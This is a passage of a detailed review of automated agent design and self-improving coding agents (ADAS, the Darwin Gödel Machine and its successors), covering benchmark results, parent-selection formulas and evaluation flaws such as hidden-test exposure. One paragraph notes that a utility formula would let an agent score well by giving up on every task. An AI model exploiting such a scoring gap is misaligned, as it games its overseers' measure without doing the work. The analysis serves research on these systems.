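Hu and colleagues take the run as evidence that the search accumulates stepping stones. The blog review questions whether the committee of experts did anything useful. ARC checks only whether the output grid is correct, so a program gets no credit for being readable, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the score fell without the experts. In their published code, the agent also splits all the feedback into single words before each revision and puts them into a Python set, apparently to remove repetition. A set does not preserve order, so the model receives the reviewers' sentences as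 a jumble of words. The gain more plausibly came from writing five programs, testing them and trying again.

### Results on four benchmarks

Hu and colleagues also ran a separate 30-iteration search on each of four benchmarks, with the same two models. DROP tests reading comprehension with some counting and arithmetic, and its F1 score gives partial credit for partly correct answers. MGSM contains grade-school math problems in several languages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Each search used 128 validation questions and 800 test questions, except the GPQA search, which used 32 and 166.

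These are the test scores from 2024, with 95% confidence intervals. OPRO is the prompt optimizer that Fernando and colleagues also used for comparison.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 73.9 ± 0.9 |
| MGSM (%) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 67.5 ± 3.3 |
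| MMLU (%) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 3.3 |
| GPQA (%) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 3.2 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are far larger than the error bars, while those on MMLU and GPQA are within them. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many MMLU and GPQA questions, and a scaffold cannot supply missing knowledge. On DROP and MGSM, many errors may have been careless mistakes that rechecking could fix. Some of the agents also kept an advantage on other benchmarks and models.

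The comparison with OPRO is the best evidence here for searching over code rather than only prompts. On MGSM, OPRO did worse than a hand-designed agent in which several copies of the model debate the answer. But the comparison does not control for computation, and an agent written in code can call the model many times per question.

Surprisingly, when the search started with an empty archive instead of hand-designed examples, it reached 67.5% on MGSM, 14 points more than with them. Hu and colleagues think the lack of examples encouraged broader exploration. The difference may also be due to chance, because the intervals reflect uncertainty about one agent's score, not the variation between searches.

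Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, report after correspondence with Hu and colleagues that the published ADAS results came from running every candidate on the test set and taking the highest score. If that applies to all four benchmarks, the test questions were not truly held out. Among 30 equally good agents on an 800-question test, the luckiest could score about three percentage points above its true accuracy. That would explain most of the gain on MMLU and GPQA, but not the gains on DROP and MGSM.

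### Whether the meta agent learns from earlier designs

The archive is supposed to let the meta agent build on its discoveries. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this directly. They kept the same four benchmarks, GPT-4o as the meta agent, GPT-3.5 as the scored model and 30 iterations, and varied only which earlier agents the meta agent could see. In their notation, each iteration runs as follows:

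Â = φ(A), f ~ Π(· | Â), s = eval(f)

A is the archive, and φ selects the part of it, Â, that goes into the prompt. The meta agent Π writes a new agent f from that prompt, and f joins the archive with its score s. El and colleagues compared three versions of φ. The cumulative version selects the whole archive, as Hu and colleagues did. The parallel version selects only the archive's seven initial, hand-designed agents, so every new agent is an independent attempt. The evolutionary version selects the seven highest-scoring agents so far.

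If the meta agent learns from its discoveries, the cumulative version should beat the parallel one. The table shows the test scores, averaged over three runs, of the agent that did best on the training questions, which were the only questions used to choose it.

| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
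| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta agent produced better agents when it saw none of its previous designs (the parallel version) than when it saw all of them (the cumulative version). The parallel version improved on the starting agents by about 7 points on average, and the cumulative version by about 3. The cumulative version also gained less than Hu and colleagues had reported for the same method, particularly on MGSM, where it gained 3 points compared with their 14.

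El and colleagues also conclude that the evolutionary version learns from its best designs, but the evidence for this is weaker. Its agents scored higher in training than the parallel version's, but slightly lower on average on the test questions. Each version was run three times, and scores differed by several points between runs, so the two are hard to tell apart. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a capable model write many agents and keeping the best, and little of it from inheritance. Inheritance may matter more in longer searches or on harder tasks, since these agents only had to answer single questions.

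It isn't clear why a fuller archive did harm. Perhaps the request for something new pushes the meta agent towards stranger designs as the list of existing ones grows. The cumulative version's agents were indeed the least alike and the most expensive to run, and many performed poorly. On MGSM, its best 15 agents averaged 22.4% on the training questions, compared with 39.8% for the parallel version.

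Other tests of Meta Agent Search also found weaknesses. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta agent and GPT-4o mini to run the agents it designed. Those agents averaged 67.2 across six benchmarks, while GPT-4o mini without any scaffold averaged 72.8. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues blame the archive, a flat list that they say records too little about what each change achieved. They were proposing a competing system, so their version of ADAS may not have been the best possible. Jwalapuram and colleagues ran the search on GPQA with GPT-5 and found that validation accuracy often peaked early and then fell or levelled off.

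### Diversity and the break-even point

A search might still be worthwhile if it produced several agents that were good at different questions. To measure this, El and colleagues listed each agent's scores on the training questions as a vector and compared pairs of agents by cosine similarity:

cos(sᵢ, sⱼ) = (sᵢ · sⱼ) / (‖sᵢ‖ ‖sⱼ‖)

Suppose two agents each solve 60 out of 100 questions. If both solve 54 of the same questions, their similarity is 54/60, or 0.9. If their successes were unrelated, both would solve about 36 of the same questions, and their similarity would be about 0.6.

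El and colleagues found that the agents mostly succeeded on the same questions, especially in the evolutionary version. The parallel version produced slightly more varied agents that performed about as well. The cumulative version had the lowest similarity, but that is not necessarily a strength, because the measure is also low for agents that fail often. A second measure, based on how many questions two agents differ on, showed similar trends.

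They also measured the share of questions that at least one of the 90 agents from three runs had solved. It averaged between 94% and 96% and was highest for the parallel version. This share means little on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and GPQA, since 90 random guessers would also cover nearly every question. It is more informative on MGSM, where the answer is a number. The parallel agents together solved 95.3% of the MGSM problems, while the best agent of each run solved only 56.2% on average. To benefit from this, a user would need to know in advance which agent to use for each problem.

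The last part of the study asks when a search pays for itself. Designing an agent has a fixed cost C₀, which covers the meta agent's work and the scoring of all the candidates. Let c be the new agent's cost per question and p the share it answers correctly, and let c′ and p′ be the same quantities for the best starting agent. The new agent has the lower cost per correct answer once the number of questions n satisfies

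n > C₀ / (p · c′/p′ − c)

provided that the denominator is positive. For example, suppose the old agent costs 1 cent per question and gets half of them right, so that each correct answer costs 2 cents. A new agent that gets 60% right must then cost less than 1.2 cents per question, or it will never catch up. If it costs 1.1 cents and the search cost $50, it breaks even after 50,000 questions.

In the experiments, the parallel version broke even at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, but never on MGSM or GPQA. The cumulative and evolutionary versions did not break even on any benchmark. The designed agents cost more per question than the starting ones, and their additional correct answers usually did not make up for the extra cost. In the cumulative version, each new design also cost more than the last because the prompt kept growing.

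Cost per correct answer is a demanding criterion on a test like MGSM, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to more than 50%. It counts a wrong answer only as wasted money. El and colleagues note that it best suits tasks where users can reliably check answers and discard the wrong ones. Where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, a more accurate agent could be worth the higher price.

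## The Darwin Gödel Machine

In ADAS, a meta agent that never changes designs the new agents. Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes all three ADAS researchers, instead had the agents under test modify their own code. A coding agent can do this because its scaffold is software, and a change that makes it a better programmer might also make its next change to itself better.

### One iteration

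The archive starts with a single agent, which has a shell and a whole-file editor. Each iteration picks a parent at random and produces one new agent from it. Agents with high scores and few working children are more likely to be picked, but low scorers still have some chance.

Suppose the draw picks an agent that still overwrites whole files. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then looks for a weakness in the agent. o1's prompt contains the agent's code and the record of a task the agent failed, including the log, the issue, the agent's patch, the hidden tests and their results. o1 must propose one improvement that would help in any repository. The prompt also gives design advice, such as avoiding endless loops and not forcing the agent to use a particular tool. o1 writes its proposal as a GitHub issue, so the agent receives it in the same form as a SWE-bench task.

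The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits its own codebase to make the change described in the issue. The edited code is the child, and the unmodified parent stays in the archive.

Each child agent first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. This saves money because weak agents are never run on the last 140 tasks.

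The archive keeps every child that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the children could still edit code. The others had damaged their own scaffold too badly to solve tasks or produce children.

### What stays fixed

The model weights stay fixed. The rules for keeping agents in the archive and sampling parents also stay fixed, because they lie outside the code that an agent can edit. Zhang and colleagues did not evolve these rules because doing so could take far more computation.

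The diagnosis step also uses the same model, o1, and the same prompt throughout the run, so an agent implements changes to itself but does not choose them. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself. Still, the system is less self-referential than its name suggests, because mainly the agent's skill at carrying out a given change can improve from one generation to the next.

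Because o1 is given the hidden tests, it could propose code that contains the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of memorisation or of overfitting to particular hidden tests. Such an inspection should catch a hard-coded answer, but it is less likely to catch a general-looking feature that happens to suit these tests. The reported SWE-bench score is not a held-out result, because o1 could read the hidden tests of the same tasks that the search used for scoring.

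### The results from 2025

In the main run, 80 iterations raised the score on a 200-task subset of SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, a hand-designed open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search thus brought a very simple agent to roughly the level of a good human design in about two weeks, for about $22,000.

The subset covers only three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. According to the published task list, 153 of the 200 tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy. An agent that became good at navigating Django's code would therefore do well on the subset.

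On Polyglot, the search's main score, measured on 50 tasks, rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on all 225 tasks, and they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The full benchmark gives the better estimate because the search chose the best agent by its score on the 50 tasks. Three Polyglot runs reached 40.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the Polyglot result did not depend on one lucky run. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run.

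### The changes the best agent inherited

Six changes separate the best SWE-bench agent from the first one. They appeared in this order:

1. The agent checks its patch and tries again if the patch is empty or changes only test files. It makes at most three attempts.
2. The editor can display a chosen range of lines.
3. The editor replaces an exact string and no longer overwrites whole files.
4. When the conversation exceeds the model's input limit, the agent replaces all but the last two messages with a summary.
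5. The agent collects up to three patches, runs the project's regression tests on each, and asks a model to pick the best.
6. The prompt for each new attempt includes the earlier patches and their test results. A model now picks among patches only if several tie for the best test score.

The third change produced an agent labelled node 24, from which many later agents descend. Its new command replaces a given string with a new one if the given string occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it leaves the file unchanged and returns an error message. To fix the date function from the earlier example, the model now has to write only the faulty condition and its correction.

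Zhang and colleagues compare node 24 with node 6, another attempt at finer editing. Node 6 kept the command that overwrites a file and added options for changing numbered lines or individual pieces of text. It scored 23.3%, while node 24 scored 40.5%. (The captions above o1's two suggestions appear to be swapped in the paper, since the request for string replacement stands under node 6.)

The comparison shows that two versions of one idea can perform very differently, but string replacement probably doesn't explain the whole 17-point difference. Node 24 had already inherited the patch check and the line-range display, whereas node 6's patch starts from the original editor. The two scores also seem to come from different task sets, since 23.3% is 14 of 60 tasks and 40.5% is 81 of 200.

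The fifth change connected parts that the first agent already had. The published patches show that the agent's code imported a function for choosing among patches and contained methods for running regression tests, but its main routine used neither. The search did useful engineering by connecting them, but this was a smaller step than designing them.

The best Polyglot agent ended up with a similar design. It makes up to three attempts, puts earlier test results in the prompt, and has editor commands for line ranges, string replacement, insertion and undo. The designs may be similar partly because o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed and wrote the changes in both runs. Some of the code is crude. For example, when the agent can't parse a test report, it estimates the number of passed tests by counting occurrences of "ok", which also appears in "not ok".

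### Whether better coders are better at improving themselves

Sakana AI, which took part in the work, states in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that an agent that performs better on coding challenges has also become better at improving itself. The paper calls this a key assumption. The whole design depends on it, because the system chooses parents by their coding skill and never measures their skill at self-improvement directly.

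The assumption first requires that self-modification be a coding task. The agent's part of it is, since the agent receives an issue and a Python repository, as in SWE-bench. But SWE-bench tasks are mostly repairs with a known correct behaviour, while a request for a better editor can be satisfied in many ways, some of which would make the agent worse. Deciding what to build is also a large part of improving an agent, and o1 does that. A coding score therefore covers only part of the skill needed for self-improvement.

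A higher score must also reflect skill that extends beyond the benchmark, because the agent's own code is not among the test tasks. The 2025 runs give some support for this, since the agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. In a recent replication, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*) ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger codebases. Over three runs, the average score on those tasks rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, but it fell slightly on SWE-bench Verified, from 64.0% to 63.3%, and on Polyglot, from 64.0% to 62.7%. Since the gain did not carry over to these other benchmarks, there is little reason to expect that it made the agent better at modifying its own code.

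The agent that takes the test should also be the agent that does the editing. This holds in the SWE-bench run, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both. In the Polyglot run, OpenAI's o3-mini solved the test tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues later tested the best Polyglot scaffold with Claude, and it solved 33.3% of the full benchmark, compared with 32.0% for the first scaffold, a difference of three tasks out of 225. The score measured with o3-mini had more than doubled, while the agent that made the edits had hardly improved as a coder, at least by this benchmark. This suggests that the run didn't need better editors to make progress.

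Finally, agents that implement changes better should have better children. One could test this by giving high-scoring and low-scoring agents the same list of issues and comparing the results, but Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment. They do report that 51.3% of children could still edit code in the full system, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. This difference may suggest that evolved agents are more reliable editors, but self-editing alone did not produce it, since the share was also 32.5% in a run where agents edited themselves but had no archive.

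Ren, Rong and colleagues also tested ELITE, a system that never scores its agents on coding tasks during the search. In each generation, the model makes seven changes to the same parent, each in a separate program. It then reads the seven programs, selects compatible changes and combines them in one descendant. Fixed checks reject programs that don't run or that break the agent's basic functions. ELITE reached 85.6% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, about one point below the Darwin Gödel Machine. It outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine on the other two benchmarks, scoring 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot.

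The researchers scored the agents from one ELITE run after it had finished. Six of the first seven changes each raised the score from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other lowered it to 3.3%. The first descendant to combine changes scored 81.7%. Four more accepted updates added five points in total. These figures don't show self-improvement speeding up as the agent becomes a better coder, although an agent that already solves four tasks in five has less room to improve. Without the fixed checks, ELITE's average fell to 59.4%, slightly below its starting score.

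The assumption is clearly right at the low end, since an agent that cannot edit code cannot improve itself. Above that threshold, there is little evidence that a higher coding score makes an agent a better parent. A capable model with a simple scaffold can apparently find most of the available improvements without ranking the agents, as long as something removes the broken ones.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

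*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a closely related system built at about the same time. The best agent so far examines the archive of earlier agents and their results, decides what to improve, and edits its own code. Because it does this without a separate model for diagnosis, more of the improvement process is open to change than in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

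The system always gives this job to the best agent, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine draws its parents at random from the archive. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to produce more variations on it.

"Best" takes cost and speed into account as well as accuracy. The utility of an agent is

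U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300))

with the score between 0 and 1, the cost per task in dollars and the time in seconds. If the agent runs out of time, the system halves the utility. For example, an agent with a score of 0.5 that spends $2 and two minutes per task gets 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. An agent that gave up on every task immediately, at no cost, would still get 0.50. The formula thus leaves a rather small gap between useful work and none, though Robeyns and colleagues do not report that their agents exploited it.

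The first agent was more elaborate than Zhang and colleagues' two-tool agent. It could delegate work to sub-agents for coding, problem solving and reasoning, and a separate language model checked every 30 seconds whether it was stuck or had strayed from the task. But its editor, too, could only overwrite whole files. The agent soon wrote what it called smart editing tools, which change a range of lines or apply a diff. In iteration 9, it added a tool that uses the structure of Python code to find where a function or variable is defined. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists among the agent's inventions a second version of this locator and a method for keeping diffs small.

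The main run used mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lasted 15 iterations. On 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to a peak of 53% in iteration 14, and the last agent scored 51%. Progress was uneven, with the agent in iteration 9 scoring 47% and the one in iteration 13 only 27%. With 50 tasks, chance can shift a score by more than ten points, so the overall rise is more credible than any single step. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, rose only from 65% to 71%.

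Part of the SWE-bench gain came from the agent working faster. Each task had a five-minute limit, which Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge probably lowered the first agent's score. A faster editor therefore raises the score by letting the agent finish in time, even if its repairs are no better. Their 53% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% are not comparable because the tasks, time limits and starting agents differ.

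A second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, showed little improvement. The main agent often just passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini. On its own, o3-mini scores 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the first agent averaged 76% across both. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted a model already trained to reason. Better tools are much less useful for answering a self-contained question than for searching and editing a large codebase.

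### How current successors score

An agent using a current model can score higher before any evolution than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did in 2025. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified as Zhang and colleagues. Its starting agent, which used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 68.3% of them.

The best-known successor is the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which chooses each parent by the results of its clade, meaning that agent and all its descendants. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* gives the Huxley-Gödel Machine's original result as 56.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Newer studies use it as a baseline. The table shows their results in per cent, with the newer method's name or description in brackets.

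| Date | Model | Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 (Mendel Gödel Machine) |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from Polyglot | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 (Mendel Gödel Machine) |
| October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 145 held-out from Polyglot | 57.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 (predicts the value of edits) |
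| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0 | 88.3 | 85.6 (ELITE) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases an edit on one failed attempt, which may have failed for reasons specific to that task. The newer Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If an agent from another lineage solved the task, the model tries to identify what that agent did differently and adapt it to the failing agent's code. Liu and colleagues also did not show the agents the hidden tests or their results during evolution. When they removed the comparison between lineages, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 74.6%. They ran few independent searches, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

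Other successors change the evaluation. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that judges work on each Polyglot task before the full test. The reviewer evolves together with the coding agent.

The October results come from the most cautious evaluation in the table. They are averaged over twelve runs on the 145 tasks, which the search never used to choose an agent. The gains are seven to eight points, compared with 27 and 42 for the two systems in the other Polyglot row. Held-out testing may explain only part of this difference, because the models and starting scaffolds also differ.

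Evolving a scaffold still helps with much stronger models. Ren, Rong and colleagues applied ELITE to mini-swe-agent, an established open-source agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5. After ten rounds, the agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, from 70.0% to 78.0% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.0% to 78.0% on tasks from Polyglot.

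## Archives, choice of parents and the success of descendants

The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every child that can still edit code, including those that score below their parents. Zhang and colleagues took this policy from research on open-ended search. They cite a 2024 definition by Edward Hughes and others, under which a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Random noise does not qualify because it is always new but not learnable.

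### Stepping stones

Open-ended search relies on stepping stones, variants that are not the best so far but make a later success possible. The agent that wrote a plan before every edit could be one. It solved 9 of 50 tasks, one fewer than its parent, so a search that bred only from the best agent would never use it again. But if a later change let agents make several attempts at a task, planning might help, because each attempt could follow a different plan. The search could reach this combination in one step from the planning agent but would need two from the best agent, and adding the planning step first would lower the score.

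Choosing only the current best agent as a parent can also fail if no small edit improves that agent's design, or if it ranked first because of a lucky test result. Every later agent then starts from the same unpromising design. Agrawal and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made GEPA always mutate the candidate with the highest average score, which halved its gain.

In the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, two ancestors of the final best agent scored below their own parents, at iterations 4 and 56. Small drops in score can be due to chance, but a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both ancestors.

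### How the Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents

Each agent in the archive has a weight that depends on its score and on how many working children it already has:

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5)))

Here a is the agent's benchmark score between 0 and 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The function s is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half at a score of 50%. An agent's chance of being the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

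| Score | Working children | s | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 28% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 38% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 34% |

The leader is the least likely agent to be chosen as a parent because it already has four working children. With none, its chance of being chosen would have been 66%. Under this rule, a new leader quickly has several children, and then other agents become more likely parents.

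Broken children do not count towards n. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run could no longer edit code, so an agent could use up many attempts without losing any selection weight. In searches that create several children at once, a popular parent may also be selected again before its last child is finished. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that deals with this by also counting children still waiting for a test.

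The sigmoid suits the scores of 2025 better than current ones. As the score rises from 20% to 50%, s increases more than tenfold, but from 70% to 85% it increases only from 0.88 to 0.97. With a current model that starts near 70%, the original rule would therefore choose almost evenly among agents with the same number of children. *Hyperagents* (2026) uses a later version in which the midpoint of the curve moves with the archive.

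### Searching without the archive

Zhang and colleagues tested the archive by changing how the system picks parents. One version kept only the most recent agent that could still edit code. Another, which they call greedy, always picked the best agent so far, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always the best parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
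| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The starting agent scored 20.0% and 14.0%, so the version without an archive made almost no progress. This is a weak test of open-ended search, though, because that version also lacked selection. It replaced the parent with any child that worked, however badly it scored, so one bad change could harm all later descendants.

The greedy version is the better comparison because it does select for high scores. It scored about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench and eight points (four of 50 tasks) below it on Polyglot. Its scores were close to those of a version in which the first agent made every change (39.0% and 28.0%). The full system's three Polyglot runs differed little, so the greedy version's 30.0% looks low. But that score appears to come from one run, and greedy searches probably vary more than others because they depend so much on the first good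 change they find.

### Whether high scorers make good parents

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents, although it limits how often it picks the leader. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high score is a sign of a good parent by comparing each agent's score in completed searches with the best score that any of its descendants reached. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the benchmark, the search method and the weighting. At 0.44, an agent's score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score. Some correlation is to be expected even if high scorers are no better at modifying themselves, because a child starts as a copy of its parent.

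*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) gives similar figures from a search that evolved algorithms for training language models. The search kept three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring parent did not eventually produce the best descendant. If scores did not predict descendants' success, this would happen in about 14 rounds. Among 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower scorer went on to have the better descendant in 26, about what chance would give. All these parents were already good enough to keep, so the figures are weak evidence about really poor ones. But 27 of 33 selected parents that scored below a standard training algorithm eventually had descendants that beat it.

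Both analyses look back at searches in which some parents had received more attempts than others. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test that put agents from the same pool through the same modification process. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four pools. This is partly because a high scorer has fewer tasks left to gain, and if its score was lucky, its children will tend to score lower. An agent whose children improve less on average can still have the best child. The researchers also found that stricter rules for admitting agents to the archive can exclude useful ones, which fits the case for stepping stones more directly.

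### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues propose choosing parents by the success of their descendants. They named their system after the biologist Julian Huxley, from whom they take the idea of a clade. The quantity they would ideally use is clade metaproductivity:

CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with a′ ranging over C(T_B, a)

T is the current tree of agents, and T_B is the tree when the budget runs out. C(T_B, a) is the clade of agent a in that final tree, and U is the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves. CMP is the expected score of the best agent in a's clade at the end of the search. This form assumes that the search can identify the best agent. An agent with a mediocre score has a high CMP if it is likely to lead to a very good agent.

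Nobody can observe CMP during a search, because it depends on agents that do not exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all test results in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solved 5 and 3 of 20. The clade solved 20 of 60, so the estimate for A is 0.33. Agent B solved 8 of 20, but its children solved 13 and 15, so its estimate is 36 of 60, or 0.60. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A as a parent, since both agents have two working children and A has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B.

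The system chooses which agent to modify by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from a Beta distribution, which covers the rates that are plausible given the clade's results. It then modifies the agent with the highest draw, which is not always the one with the highest estimate. A clade with few tests has a wide distribution, so its agent sometimes gets the highest draw, and the system can then test the clade further. As the budget runs down, the system narrows the distributions and chooses the agents with the highest estimates more often.

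The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from creating new ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a fixed set of tasks as soon as it is created, even if it fails many of the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that have done well so far. Good agents therefore contribute more results to their clade's average, which moves it closer to the scores of the best members. The system creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so a budget of 800 tests allows about 55 agents.

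### What the theorem assumes

Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true CMP could reproduce the choices of a Gödel machine. The proof requires a much simpler setting than Schmidhuber's. The only reward is the final agent's score. An agent's chance of solving a task doesn't depend on when it is tested or on what came before. The machine has access to its utility function and its budget, its proofs use none of the budget, and every modification uses exactly one unit.

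After each modification, the machine must keep either the parent or the child, and it can never return to an agent it has discarded. Every agent it can still reach descends from the one it keeps, so the CMP of each option is the expected final result of choosing it. The machine should therefore choose the option with the higher CMP, keeping the parent if they tie.

This is close to saying that someone who knows the value of every option can choose well. The assumptions also remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, including the time that proofs take and a world that changes while the machine computes. The theorem does not cover the estimate of CMP, which is a pooled average of past results. That average can differ widely from the expected best result of a future search, for instance when a clade contains many failures and one excellent agent. The theorem therefore explains why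 CMP is a sensible target, but only experiments can show whether the estimate is good.

### How well the estimate works

The average for an agent's clade already includes the clade's best agent. To test the estimate, Wang, Piękos and colleagues therefore removed the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, then checked whether the remaining branches predicted how good that descendant was. The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests.

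| Basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (Self-Improving Coding Agent) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade estimate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The clade estimate is ahead in every column, but only slightly in the unweighted SWE-bench figures. The comparison is also indirect, because each row comes from that method's own search and so describes different agents. The last row includes only agents with at least two branches of descendants, since an agent with one has no results left after the removal. The data points are not independent either, because an agent often shares its best descendant with its parent. Clades are probably informative, but these figures don't establish how much better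 they are than scores.

All three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. For Polyglot, two Qwen3-Coder models of different sizes did this work.

| System | SWE-bench Verified subset (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | 20.3 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0 | 25.4 |
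| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 27.1 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 30.5 |

The systems rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but the differences are small. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Polyglot scores are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, on which it again led by two. The Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests, so its 50.0% score comes from less than half the budget.

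The difference in computing time was larger. On SWE-bench, the new system used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. Some of that saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, which does not depend on clades. The new system also changed both the testing schedule and the choice of parents, so the scores do not show which change helped.

A larger run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks, although the search had used the same tasks to choose the agent. The final score was higher than that of the best human-designed agent listed for the same model at the time.

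Credit for descendants can also mislead the search. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites the selection rule of its own search. In one run, the agent scored each lineage by the higher of its own score and its best child's score. This kept a parent with a score of 1.13 ahead of a candidate with 2.85, and led to the two worst results of the batch. The agent then cut the weight of children's scores to 5%. A pooled average is less crude than a rule based on a single best child, and perhaps less error-prone, but it has a similar weakness, because an ancestor keeps the credit for its descendants even when they have become better starting points.

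### Sharing discoveries between lineages

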